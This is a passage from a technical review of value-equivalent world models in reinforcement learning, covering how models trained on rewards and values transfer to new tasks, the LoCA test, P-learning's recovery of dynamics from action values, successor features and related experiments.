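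This holds whenever $v'$ is a weighted sum of functions whose averages the model already gets right. The model always gets the averages of constant functions right, because probabilities add up to 1. In the two-room example, every function whose average the swapped model gets right has the same value at K and G, and so does any weighted sum of them. The model therefore can't handle a reward that differs between the two rooms.

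If the sum above is never larger than $e$ in absolute value, the model's value for the policy is off by at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. For the policy that always goes left, $e$ is 1 and the bound is 9. The actual error is only 0.9, because the agent chooses between the rooms just once per episode.

Successor features, an older technique, have a similar limit. They split a value function into a part that depends on the transitions and a part that depends on the reward. Letcher and colleagues point out that successor features cover only rewards that are weighted sums of a shared set of features. Kim describes a latent state as sufficient for control if it preserves the optimal values, which also depend on the reward. Training on many rewards or goals makes the model cover more functions.

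### Four ways in which a task can change

| What changes | Example with the two rooms | Risk for a model trained only on values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Only K pays | States that the model merged or swapped now differ in value |
| Dynamics | A blocked passage makes left lead to G as well | The learned transitions are out of date, and false ones may bypass the place that changed |
| Appearance | Both rooms get new paint | The encoder may have relied on a cue that is gone |
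| Starting states | The agent starts in a cellar it has never visited | The model has had no training there |

When the dynamics change, any learned model is wrong until it is updated with new data, but a value-only model may also make poor use of that data. In the earlier corridor example, a false model has the agent jump from the fourth square to the second or stay where it is. If a wall now blocks the way out of the third square, the agent can learn this by standing there. The false model would still give the fourth square a value of 0.729, because its path from there to the exit never passes through the third. In a model with the real transitions, the same observation would lower the fourth square's value to 0.

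Training on values can help when a new task changes the environment's appearance, because the encoder can ignore wall colours and backgrounds. But it may still represent them, especially if they never varied in training. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tests whether a TD-MPC agent's latent states reveal which of several rooms the agent is in, and whether they represent its position and direction consistently across rooms. It concludes that a learned latent state does not automatically become independent of the physical context.

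A new starting state raises the same problem as an unfamiliar policy, since both take the agent to places where it has little data.

Models that reconstruct images also have trouble with large changes. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, tested a video-based model with training data from 200 tasks, along with their own modified version. The modified version divides the latent state into groups according to whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the results were:

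| Tasks | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six variants with a new background, object or maze layout | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | About the same as random | About the same as random |

The variants are based on only six of the ten training tasks, so the higher scores in the second row do not mean that the change tested there made the tasks easier. The last row shows that failure in a new environment is not by itself evidence against value-only training.

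### Faults in the encoder, the dynamics and the reward head

A latent model can fail on a new reward because of a fault in its encoder, its dynamics or its reward head (the part of the network that predicts rewards), and each fault needs a different repair. The next table assumes that the agent has visited both rooms equally often under the new reward and that only one part of the model is wrong.

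| Fault | Predicted value of left | Predicted value of right | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder gives K and G the same latent state | 0.45 | 0.45 | Retrain the encoder on observations |
| The dynamics swap the two latent states | 0 | 0.9 | Retrain the dynamics on transitions |
| The reward head still predicts 1 in both rooms | 0.9 | 0.9 | Retrain the reward head on new rewards |

If the encoder merges the rooms, a new reward head can do no better than predict their average reward, 0.5. More planning won't help, because the planner uses only the merged state. The agent can repair the encoder without new experience if it has kept its old observations and someone relabels them with the new rewards. Stored latent states aren't enough, because they don't record which room the agent was in.

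Faulty dynamics are easier to repair than the reward head, value function or policy. Old transitions are enough to correct the dynamics, because the layout of the rooms has not changed. The other three always need new information about the task.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show why common diagnostics may not distinguish these faults. They let a planner control CartPole using the true simulator as its model, then damaged one part at a time. When they added noise to the transitions, a separate network could still recover the physical state perfectly from the latent state, but reward and latent rollout consistency both fell. When they left the transitions exact and damaged the encoder, consistency could collapse while reward stayed high. Accurate state recovery therefore doesn't guarantee good dynamics, and low consistency can come from the encoder alone.

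*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) uses the same separation to adapt a TD-MPC2 agent that has already learned many tasks. The agent has a learned vector for each old task, which controls how the shared network behaves. On a new task, the agent explores at random for a short time, then picks the old vector that gives the encoder and dynamics the lowest self-prediction loss. Keeping that choice fixed, it picks another for the reward, policy and value parts, based on their own losses. The agent can reuse the dynamics of one old task and the reward predictions of another.

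An experiment to isolate the effect of value-only training would have to train two models with the same architecture on the same data, one of them with an additional loss, and then change the reward. Published transfer tests tend to change something else as well.

### Adapting to a local change in reward

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The test has three phases:

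1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains everywhere and learns to head for T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent can start anywhere again, and the team measures how soon it heads for T2.

An agent with a good model and a good planner should head for T2 as soon as the third phase begins. It has seen the new reward at T1, and it learned the way to T2 in the first phase.

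The score, LoCA regret, is the share of test episodes in which the agent fails to reach T2, summed over all training steps in the third phase. An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and then passes every test has a regret of 2,000. The table also gives the regret of agents that learned the second task from scratch. All figures are in thousands of steps.

| Environment and method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
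|---|---|---|
| Grid, model that predicts 1 step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Grid, model that predicts 2 steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Grid, model that predicts 5 steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Mountain Car, Sarsa(λ), a model-free method | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Mountain Car, MuZero with its best settings | 15.2 | 2.2 |

On the grid, models that predicted further ahead learned a single task faster but adapted much worse when the reward changed. The 5-step model takes the agent's current state and action and predicts where the agent will be five steps later. That depends on the four actions in between, which the agent chose under its old policy. When the reward changes, the agent should turn around after the first step, but the model still predicts that it will carry on towards T1.

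Another grid experiment shows the drawback and the benefit of keeping irrelevant detail. A model-based agent that planned thoroughly at every step had a LoCA regret of zero. Adding a random variable that had no effect on the task multiplied the number of states by five. The agent's regret when learning from scratch then rose from 7,300 to 33,000 steps, but its LoCA regret stayed at zero.

On Mountain Car, a simple task, MuZero adapted much better than the model-free method but still not perfectly. Doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the parts of MuZero that depend on its past behaviour, as with the 5-step model, but call for more experiments.

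Missing structure is another possible cause. In the first phase, the optimal value of most states depends only on how far they are from T1. A model trained on these values could leave out how far each state is from T2, which the agent needs in the third phase. The team did not examine MuZero's latent states, so the test can't show whether this happened.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that the planning method alone can cause the failure. They compared two agents with the same kind of one-step model on a grid. One updated the values of randomly chosen states, and the other updated only the value of its current state. Both did equally well on the first task, but only the agent that updated random states adapted to the new one. The other never left the zone around T1, so it never corrected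 its values for states outside it. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero also updates its value function only on states it has visited.

They also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, whose models reconstruct images, on a version of the task with a two-joint arm. Neither agent adapted. When DreamerV2 kept all its old data, its model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared the data between phases, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. LoCA failures are therefore not specific to value-only models.

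Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed how these agents store their data. A standard replay buffer discards its oldest samples when it is full. Theirs discards the oldest samples close to each new one, with closeness based on a learned measure of how many actions separate two states. This quickly removes old rewards near T1 while keeping data from the rest of the environment. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better with this change, so data handling was a major cause of their failure. The team did not test MuZero.

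*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes two harder versions of LoCA. One makes the rewards random, and the other also changes the transitions.

### Which parts of MuZero transfer

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, studied which parts of MuZero are useful on a new task. Their agents first explored without a task, earning a curiosity reward for unfamiliar observations. The team then copied some or all of the network's weights to a new agent and trained it on a task.

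The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as gathering materials and making tools. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then trained on the task for one million. The score averages the success rates, with extra weight on rare achievements.

| Exploration | Training on the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 |
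| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 |

Exploring with a model helped most when the agent also used the model on the new task. To find out why, Walker and colleagues transferred fewer and fewer parts. Performance dropped when they left out the dynamics function and dropped further when they left out the policy. Leaving out the parts that predict reward and value from the encoded observation made no visible difference, which makes sense because those parts had learned to predict curiosity rewards.

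The benefit was smaller in robot simulations. In RoboDesk, where the arm and objects stayed the same, the pretrained agent learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better. In Meta-World, where the new tasks involved objects the agent had not seen, pretraining gave only a small advantage, which disappeared after about 20 million of the 85 million frames.

The version of MuZero in these experiments also had a self-prediction loss, so they don't test a value-only model. They also used a curiosity reward, which can depend on anything visible and changes as the agent gets used to what it sees. A model that predicts this reward probably has to keep more detail than one that predicts the reward of a single task.

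### When reward and value losses also train the encoder

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the losses. The robots in this work learn tasks from demonstrations and receive no rewards. Each robot learns a reward function that scores the demonstrations higher than its own attempts, and this function keeps changing as the robot improves. In the system, called MPAIL2, only a self-prediction loss trains the encoder and the dynamics.

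In a simulated block-pushing task with camera images, they also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, as TD-MPC2 does. They rescaled the training signals so that neither the new losses nor the self-prediction loss dominated. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of the training. This never happened in the original system.

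A collapsed encoder is an extreme case of merging states. While the encoder was collapsed, the learned reward did not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, so the robot had nothing to learn from. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the losses, because the architecture and the task stayed the same. But both versions had a self-prediction loss, so neither was value-only. The learned reward is also an unusually unstable target, whereas TD-MPC2 trains its encoder in the same way on fixed rewards and solves many tasks. The team tested the modified version on only one task, so the result doesn't show how well its latent states would transfer.

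Removing reward and value losses from the encoder doesn't guarantee a detailed model either. In a test with a real robot, Han and colleagues replaced the action the robot had taken with another its planner might have chosen. The model's error in predicting the next learned reward rose by only about 9%, so its predictions depended modestly on the action.

### Replacing the reward function directly

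If the designer can write down the new reward, the agent may not need to learn it. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, modified DreamerV3 so that its model predicts rewards only through a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. The model first estimates these properties, $u$, from the two parts of its latent state, $h_t$ and $z_t$. A separate function then gives the reward for each value of $u$:

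$$p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) = \sum_{u} p(r_t \mid u)\; p(u \mid h_t, z_t)$$

To set a new task, the designer replaces $p(r_t \mid u)$ and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose the new goal is to reach one square on a grid. If the model gives a 90% chance that the agent is in the right column and an independent 80% chance that it is in the right row, the predicted probability of reward is 72%.

In the two-room example, the property would be the name of the room. The model has to learn these names correctly, but it can't learn them from the old reward, which is the same in both rooms. Tamassia and colleagues therefore trained some models with the true properties labeled in every state, others with labels in only a few states, such as possible goals, and a third group with no labels.

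They trained the models in Sokoban and four versions of a building with four rooms. They then moved the goal to the opposite side and planned with tree search in the model, without further training or new experience.

| Model used for planning | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Learned model with labels in every state | 75.6% |
| Learned model with labels in a few states | 69.6% |
| Perfect simulator | 79.3% |

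The learned models performed nearly as well as the perfect simulator, so many of the failures probably came from the limited search. The hardest tasks needed long plans, and in the larger 3D building neither learned model solved any of them.

The team also trained new policies entirely inside the learned models. With labels in every state, the agents adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately. DreamerV3 adapted to only one, even though the team relabelled its old data with the new rewards and trained a new reward head. It succeeded only when they also retrained the rest of its model.

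This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training loss. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations, so it isn't a value-only model, and in two of the environments it had not reliably learned the original task. The labels also gave the new models information that DreamerV3 never received. But the models without labels adapted in four of the five environments with the same relabelled data, so the way they predicted rewards seems to have helped.

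The method works only for rewards that depend on the chosen properties. If those were only coordinates, a new task's reward for facing north could not be defined, even if the model's latent state contained the agent's direction.

### What further training can restore

The case against value-only models is strongest when the agent has to succeed on its first attempt. If it can keep learning, it can often recover information it didn't need for the old task. Suppose the encoder has merged rooms K and G into one latent state. Once the agent has visited both rooms under the new reward, that state has led to a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The rooms still look different, so training can reduce the prediction error by separating them. But visiting both rooms first may be slow or dangerous in a real environment.

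An old model can also save a lot of training. In the Mountain Car test, training in the first two phases of LoCA cut MuZero's regret on the second task by about 85%. This is the clearest of these results for a model trained only on rewards, values and policies. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the new reward at T1 in advance, but the model-free method had the same advantage and improved much less.

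Han and colleagues tested transfer on real robots, which learned to move an object in one direction and then in the opposite direction. The table shows success rates on the second task.

| Task | Best checkpoint, with transfer | Best checkpoint, from scratch | Last checkpoint, with transfer | Last checkpoint, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 90% | 88% | 64% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a block | 94% | 53% | 47% | 43% |

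With transfer, the pushing robot reached its best performance after 60 episodes instead of 140. Much of this advantage had disappeared by the end of training, when success rates had fallen in all four cases. Transferring only the encoder and the dynamics worked about as well as transferring everything. Because these parts had not been trained on rewards or values, the result supports reusing a general model but doesn't show how well a value-only model would transfer.

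The old policy, by contrast, can hurt performance on the new task. Han and colleagues also tested a version of the system that acts directly from its policy, without planning. On the pushing task, transfer lowered this version's best success rate from 53% to 14%. They suggest that planning allows the robot to ignore an old policy that no longer suits the task.

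## When rewards and values are enough to recover the dynamics

A model that fits the values under one reward may not fit them under another. Learning values under both rewards therefore rules out many of the wrong models that fit the first set alone. With enough different rewards, only the true dynamics fit all the values.

In the two-room example, rooms K and G are both worth 1 under the first reward, while under the second K is worth 1 and G is worth 0. Going left at the start has a value of 0.9 in both cases, so with a discount of 0.9 its next state must have an average value of 1. If left leads to K with probability $x$ and otherwise to G, the two rewards give

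$$1 \cdot x + 1 \cdot (1-x) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot (1-x) = 1$$

Every $x$ satisfies the equation for the first reward, but only $x = 1$ satisfies the equation for the second. Left therefore always leads to K, which excludes the model that swaps the rooms.

The second reward alone would not be enough. Under it, going right, G and the end are all worth 0, so going right could lead to G or straight to the end. The first reward rules out the end, because only K and G are worth 1 under it.

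### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

Letcher and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method for agents that learn action values for several goals. Each goal $g$ is a reward function $r_g$, and the agent receives the reward on entering a state. Arriving in state $s'$ is then worth

$$M(g, s') = r_g(s') + \gamma\, v_g(s')$$

where $v_g$ is the value function of the agent's policy for that goal. The value of an action is the average of this quantity over the possible next states:

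$$\sum_{s'} M(g,s')\, p(s' \mid s,a) = Q_g(s,a) \qquad \text{for every goal } g$$

An agent normally uses the Bellman equation to find the action values. Letcher and colleagues treat the action values, rewards and policies as known and solve for the transition probabilities $p$. This gives a system of linear equations, $Mp = Q$, for each state and action, where $M$ has one row per goal and one column per state.

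Their algorithm, P-learning, starts from a guess $p_0$ and corrects it repeatedly:

$$p_{n+1} = p_n - \alpha M^\top (M p_n - Q)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the values implied by the current guess and the values the agent has learned. Multiplying by $M^\top$ distributes the correction over the next states, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. In the two-room example, if the agent receives the rewards on entering the rooms, the rows of $M$ are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and $Q$ for going left is (1, 1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, a starting guess of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.75, 0.5) after one update and approaches the true answer, (1, 0), with further updates.

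The intermediate guess adds up to 1.25, so it is not a probability distribution. This does no harm here because the final answer is valid. When the final answer might not be valid, the designer can move each guess to the nearest distribution or use a neural network whose outputs always add up to 1.

If the step size is small enough, P-learning converges to

$$p_\infty = M^+ Q + (I - M^+ M)\, p_0$$

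Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best-fitting solution even when $M$ has no ordinary inverse. If the columns of $M$ are linearly independent, $M^+M = I$, so the last term disappears and the starting guess has no effect on the result. Otherwise, the last term preserves the part of the starting guess that the values don't determine. With only the first reward in the two-room example, a guess of (0.2, 0.8) never changes, because it already gives the right value.

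This leftover term is the ambiguity that value equivalence allows. When it is zero, only the environment's actual transition probabilities fit the agent's values for all its goals.

For large environments, P-learning trains a neural network to reduce the squared error in the Bellman equation. Each update needs two independent next states, which the model supplies, so the method uses no recorded transitions.

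### How many goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues prove the following sufficient conditions, assuming exact action values. A threshold goal gives a reward of 1 within a fixed distance of a target. A Gaussian goal gives a reward that falls off smoothly with distance from the target, along a bell curve.

| States | Transitions | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Deterministic | One, for almost every reward function |
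| Finite | Random | As many as there are states, for almost every choice of reward functions |
| Continuous | Deterministic | A large but finite number of Gaussian goals, or threshold goals covering the whole state space and a margin around it |
| Continuous | Random | Gaussian goals filling some region, however small, or threshold goals covering the whole state space and a margin around it |

One reward function can be enough in a deterministic environment because the agent only has to identify a single next state. Suppose entering K gives a reward of 1 and entering G gives 0.8. If the agent's policy is to go left, arriving in K is worth 1, the start 0.9, G 0.8 and the end 0. An action worth 0.8 must therefore lead to G. If transitions can be random, the same action might instead lead to K 80% of the time and to the end otherwise.

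"Almost every" excludes rewards that make two states worth exactly the same. Such rewards are a negligible fraction of all possible ones, but people often choose them, as in a maze with a single goal or a game that only rewards winning. Adding random noise to the reward breaks the ties, but if the resulting differences are small, the agent's values must be very accurate to reveal them. No method can guarantee the right answer once the errors in these values, added up over the goals, reach half the gap between the two most similar states.

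Some environments fall between deterministic and fully random. A robot, for example, can reach only nearby positions in one step. If each action can lead to at most $N$ states and the designer knows which ones, $N-1$ goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the designer doesn't know which states, $2N-1$ goals are enough.

The results for continuous states need stronger assumptions. In a deterministic environment with $d$ state variables, $2d+1$ Gaussian goals can be enough if the value functions are very smooth and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. Without the smoothness assumption, the number of goals used in the proof grows exponentially with $d$. For random transitions, all the proofs for continuous states assume that the agent follows the same policy for every goal, and the case where the policy changes with the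 goal remains open.

### Why more policies can't replace more rewards

Letcher and colleagues prove that an agent can know the values of every policy under one reward, at every discount factor, and still be unable to determine the environment's dynamics.

Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms with equal probability, and the agent then stays in that room forever, whatever it does. The first room gives a reward of 0 per step, the second 1 and the third 2. An incorrect model always sends the agent to the second room. The average reward is 1 per step in both the environment and the model, so the values agree for every policy and every discount factor. Adding a second reward that equals 1 in the second room and 0 in the others reveals the error, because its average per step is 1/3 in the environment and 1 in the model.

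Grimm and colleagues show that with enough policies and functions, only the true model remains. That is consistent with this result because their functions can be arbitrary, while here every function is a value function for the same reward.

### Models extracted from trained agents

To test the theory, Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a form of Q-learning, extracted a model from each agent's values, and used that model to plan for goals the agent had never trained on. They first ran this test in three versions of Four Rooms with 68 squares.

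| Version | Training goals | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic moves | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of the moves sideways | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four squares teleport the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

Two of these results depended on more than the original rewards and values. In the deterministic version, the team subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from the reward in every square so that no two squares were worth the same. This noise could be as large as the reward for reaching the goal. In the windy version, they limited the extraction method to next states in which the agent stayed put or moved to a neighbouring square. That leaves five possible next states, for which the theory requires four goals.

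The general result guarantees recovery with 68 goals, but fewer were enough for the teleporting version. This may be because most of its moves are still deterministic and the extraction method only allowed valid probabilities.

In Reacher, the task with the two-joint arm, the agent trained on only four fingertip targets, all at the same distance from the centre. Plans made with the extracted model were still nearly optimal when the goal was a target twice as far away, a particular pair of joint angles, or a particular pair of joint speeds. None of the training goals specified speed, but the values contain information about it because how soon the fingertip reaches a target depends on how fast the joints are moving.

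By the same argument, several rewards can't recover a part of the environment unless at least one of them depends on it, directly or through its consequences. In the earlier example with two levers and a lamp, adding more rewards for pulling the levers would reveal nothing about the lamp.

The agent's values in Reacher were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The values may have been wrong overall but still consistent from one state to the next, which is what the extraction relies on. The small model error is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The network predicts a change from the current state, and a single step changes the state only slightly, so even a model that predicted no change could have a fairly small error. Planning is a better test because a model that predicted no change would be useless for planning.

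In Mountain Car, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their error, and some of that may come from using the same extraction method for both.

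Finally, they varied the size of the Reacher agent's network. Across 42 sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models (rank correlation 0.98). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found almost no relation between reward and latent rollout consistency across 30 tasks, but they examined one agent's explicit latent dynamics. The Reacher result compares models extracted from the values of differently sized versions of one agent on one task.

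### What the extraction takes for granted

P-learning needs the set of possible states, the reward function for each goal, the agent's policy and its action values. From these it can infer which state follows which, but it can't discover a variable that is missing from the state description. The theory does not cover partially observed environments.

Small errors in the values can cause large errors in the model if the goals are too similar. Suppose the second reward in the two-room example is 1 in K and 0.99 in G. If the agent values going left at 0.99 instead of 1 under this reward, this error of 0.01 makes the recovered model predict that going left leads to G instead of K. The general error bound contains the size of $M^+$, which becomes large in such cases.

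The equations also use the value of every action, including those the agent rarely takes. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that MuZero's value estimates are least accurate after such actions.

MuZero normally trains on one reward, and in most games many positions have the same value under that reward. These results therefore don't imply that MuZero's dynamics function becomes faithful to the environment when its values are good. Training on many tasks helps only if they share the same dynamics. If the tasks use different robot bodies, they provide few equations about the dynamics of any one body.

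### Recovering a model from behaviour alone

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a related claim without using values. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take this action", and its depth is the number of steps.

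The proof recovers each transition probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 70% of the time, and the agent must try it ten times. With its first move, the agent bets that the state will follow either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A good agent bets on "more than" up to $k = 6$ and on "at most" from $k = 7$. The switch gives an estimate of 7 in 10.

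If the agent can reach every goal up to depth $n$, with a probability of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent with $n = 201$ and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.05. For a true probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may know little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

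The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time without knowing anything, and so meets any weaker standard.

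The theorem requires far more than competence at one task. Letcher and colleagues calculate that recovering a whole environment takes $d\,|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ goals of depth $d$, which is $18{,}496\,d$ goals for their version of Four Rooms. An agent with a value-equivalent model for a single reward need not be good at these goals. The theorem also shows only that someone could work out the dynamics from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with them.

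### What successor features transfer

Successor features let an agent reuse what it has learned under one reward without recovering the transition probabilities. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of fixed features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happens in a step, and the weights $w$ give the reward for each feature. For a given policy, the agent learns the expected discounted sum of each feature, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. The policy's action values under any weights $w$ are then $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$.

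In the two-room example, one feature could count rewards collected in K and a second could count rewards collected in G. The successor features at the start are (0.9, 0) for left and (0, 0.9) for right. With weights of (1, 1), both actions are worth 0.9. With weights of (1, 0), left is still worth 0.9 but right is worth 0. The agent can therefore choose correctly under the second reward as soon as it knows the weights.

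An agent can store successor features for several policies. On a new task, it calculates each policy's action values and takes the action with the highest value overall, a method called generalised policy improvement. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes this as a form of transfer learning. The method reuses old policies and does not search for new ones, so it may miss a plan that differs greatly from all of them.

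*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes the assumption of linear rewards as a practical limitation. Letcher and colleagues write that in Reacher, successor features based on position could not have solved the new tasks for joint angles and speeds, because the optimal values for those tasks are not weighted sums of the values for the training goals. The extracted model could solve these tasks by calculating new values from the dynamics.

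Successor features also determine the transitions if there is one feature for every state. With only a few features, they preserve the information needed for a family of rewards but can leave the dynamics ambiguous.

### Learning from costs in linear systems

Under special conditions, a single reward can be enough to recover the dynamics even when the agent can't see the state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* proves this for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs (a cost is a negative reward).

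The learner applies random controls and records noisy observations and costs. It then fits a quadratic function of its recent observations and controls to the total cost over the next few steps. Factoring that function gives an encoder that turns the recent history into a latent state. Finally, the learner estimates the latent dynamics and computes the best controller for them.

The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, which excludes anything like the lamp. It also assumes that the system is stable and that the controls can influence every part of the state, along with some other conditions. Under these conditions, the gap between the learned controller's average cost and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recording. Part I of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* gives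 guarantees for tasks of fixed length whose dynamics change over time, and Part II covers tasks that continue indefinitely under fixed dynamics.

Part II also studies a version that learns the latent dynamics as MuZero does, by predicting future costs. It finds that one-step predictions can leave the encoder and the dynamics using different coordinates, because a quadratic cost can stay the same when the latent state rotates or changes sign.

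For example, suppose the true state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$ and the cost of a state is $x_t^2$. A false model predicts $-0.5x_t - u_t$. Starting from 2 with a control of 1 at each step, the two give:

| Step | True state | Predicted state | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model correctly predicts the one-step cost from any starting state and with any control, but it fails at the second step. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* fixes this by fitting a matrix that maps each predicted latent state to the encoding of the next real history. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, but the paper's proof does not cover that method because the multi-step loss is much harder to analyse.

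Learning from costs also takes more data than fitting the observations directly. As the recording gets longer, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods, but the error from learning from costs grows faster with the number of dimensions. For example, a history of ten steps with three observed numbers and one control per step contains 40 numbers. A quadratic function of them has 820 coefficients to estimate, and each time step provides only one cost.

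### Better planning with larger latent errors

An agent may not need to predict its latent states accurately to transfer to new goals. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained agents on recorded data to reach any goal state they were given. The model learns only from values, so no loss compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the real next state. Instead, after each predicted step, the model estimates the value of the current situation for a chosen goal. Training compares this estimate with a target calculated from the number of steps the recording took to reach that goal.

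VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of attempts on average across 17 datasets with exact states, compared with 32.9% for the best of five model-free methods. On 13 datasets with camera images, it reached 37.6%, compared with 27.5%. Three agents that train their latent states to predict future ones, including TD-MPC2, scored zero on 12 of the image datasets.

For a more direct test, Hu and Xu replaced the value loss on predicted states with a self-prediction loss and left the rest of the system unchanged. On four datasets, this reduced the error in predicting the next latent state by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate did not improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one dataset and from 79.2% to zero on another.

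The comparison is unfair to self-prediction in that this version had no safeguard against a collapsed encoder, which agents with a self-prediction loss normally need. The latent states did collapse on the dataset where success fell to zero.

VPFlow's advantage over the other planning agents may also come partly from its search. It searches over the random inputs to a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions, which keeps its plans close to those actions. Across all 30 datasets, it succeeded 52.1% of the time with this search, 28.0% without search, and 10.0% with a conventional search over actions using the same value-trained model.

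A large latent error also doesn't prove that the model's dynamics are wrong. Two different latent vectors may represent the same state if they have the same value for every goal. In one image-based task, Hu and Xu found that VPFlow's predicted latent states were further from the real encodings than those of the self-prediction version, but usually closer in value for the current goal. They did not report whether the values agreed for all other goals, which would show whether the model had confused different states.

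The new goals were also of the same kind as the training goals, since each was to reach a particular state. VPFlow is therefore good evidence that this kind of transfer doesn't require accurate latent predictions, but it doesn't show that the model would work for an unrelated reward.

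## Adding other prediction targets to keep more of the environment

Many different rewards can reveal an environment's dynamics, but a designer often has only one. The agent still gets other information at every step, because it observes the next state and knows which action it took. Training can make the model predict some of this too, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward and value}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$$

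The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the extra target counts. The table gives four common targets. The encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the observation $o_t$, and the model predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1}$, from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. The decoder $d$ and the action predictor $I$ are additional networks.

| Target | Loss for one step | Lowest loss if all observations share one latent state |
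|---|---|---|
| Next latent state (self-prediction) | $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ | Zero |
| Observation (reconstruction) | $\lVert d(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2$ | The variance of the observations |
| Action (inverse prediction) | $\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$ | The variance of the actions |
| The real next state among $N$ candidates (contrastive) | $-\log \dfrac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_{t+1},\, z_{t+1})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_{t+1},\, z_j)}}$ | $\log N$ |

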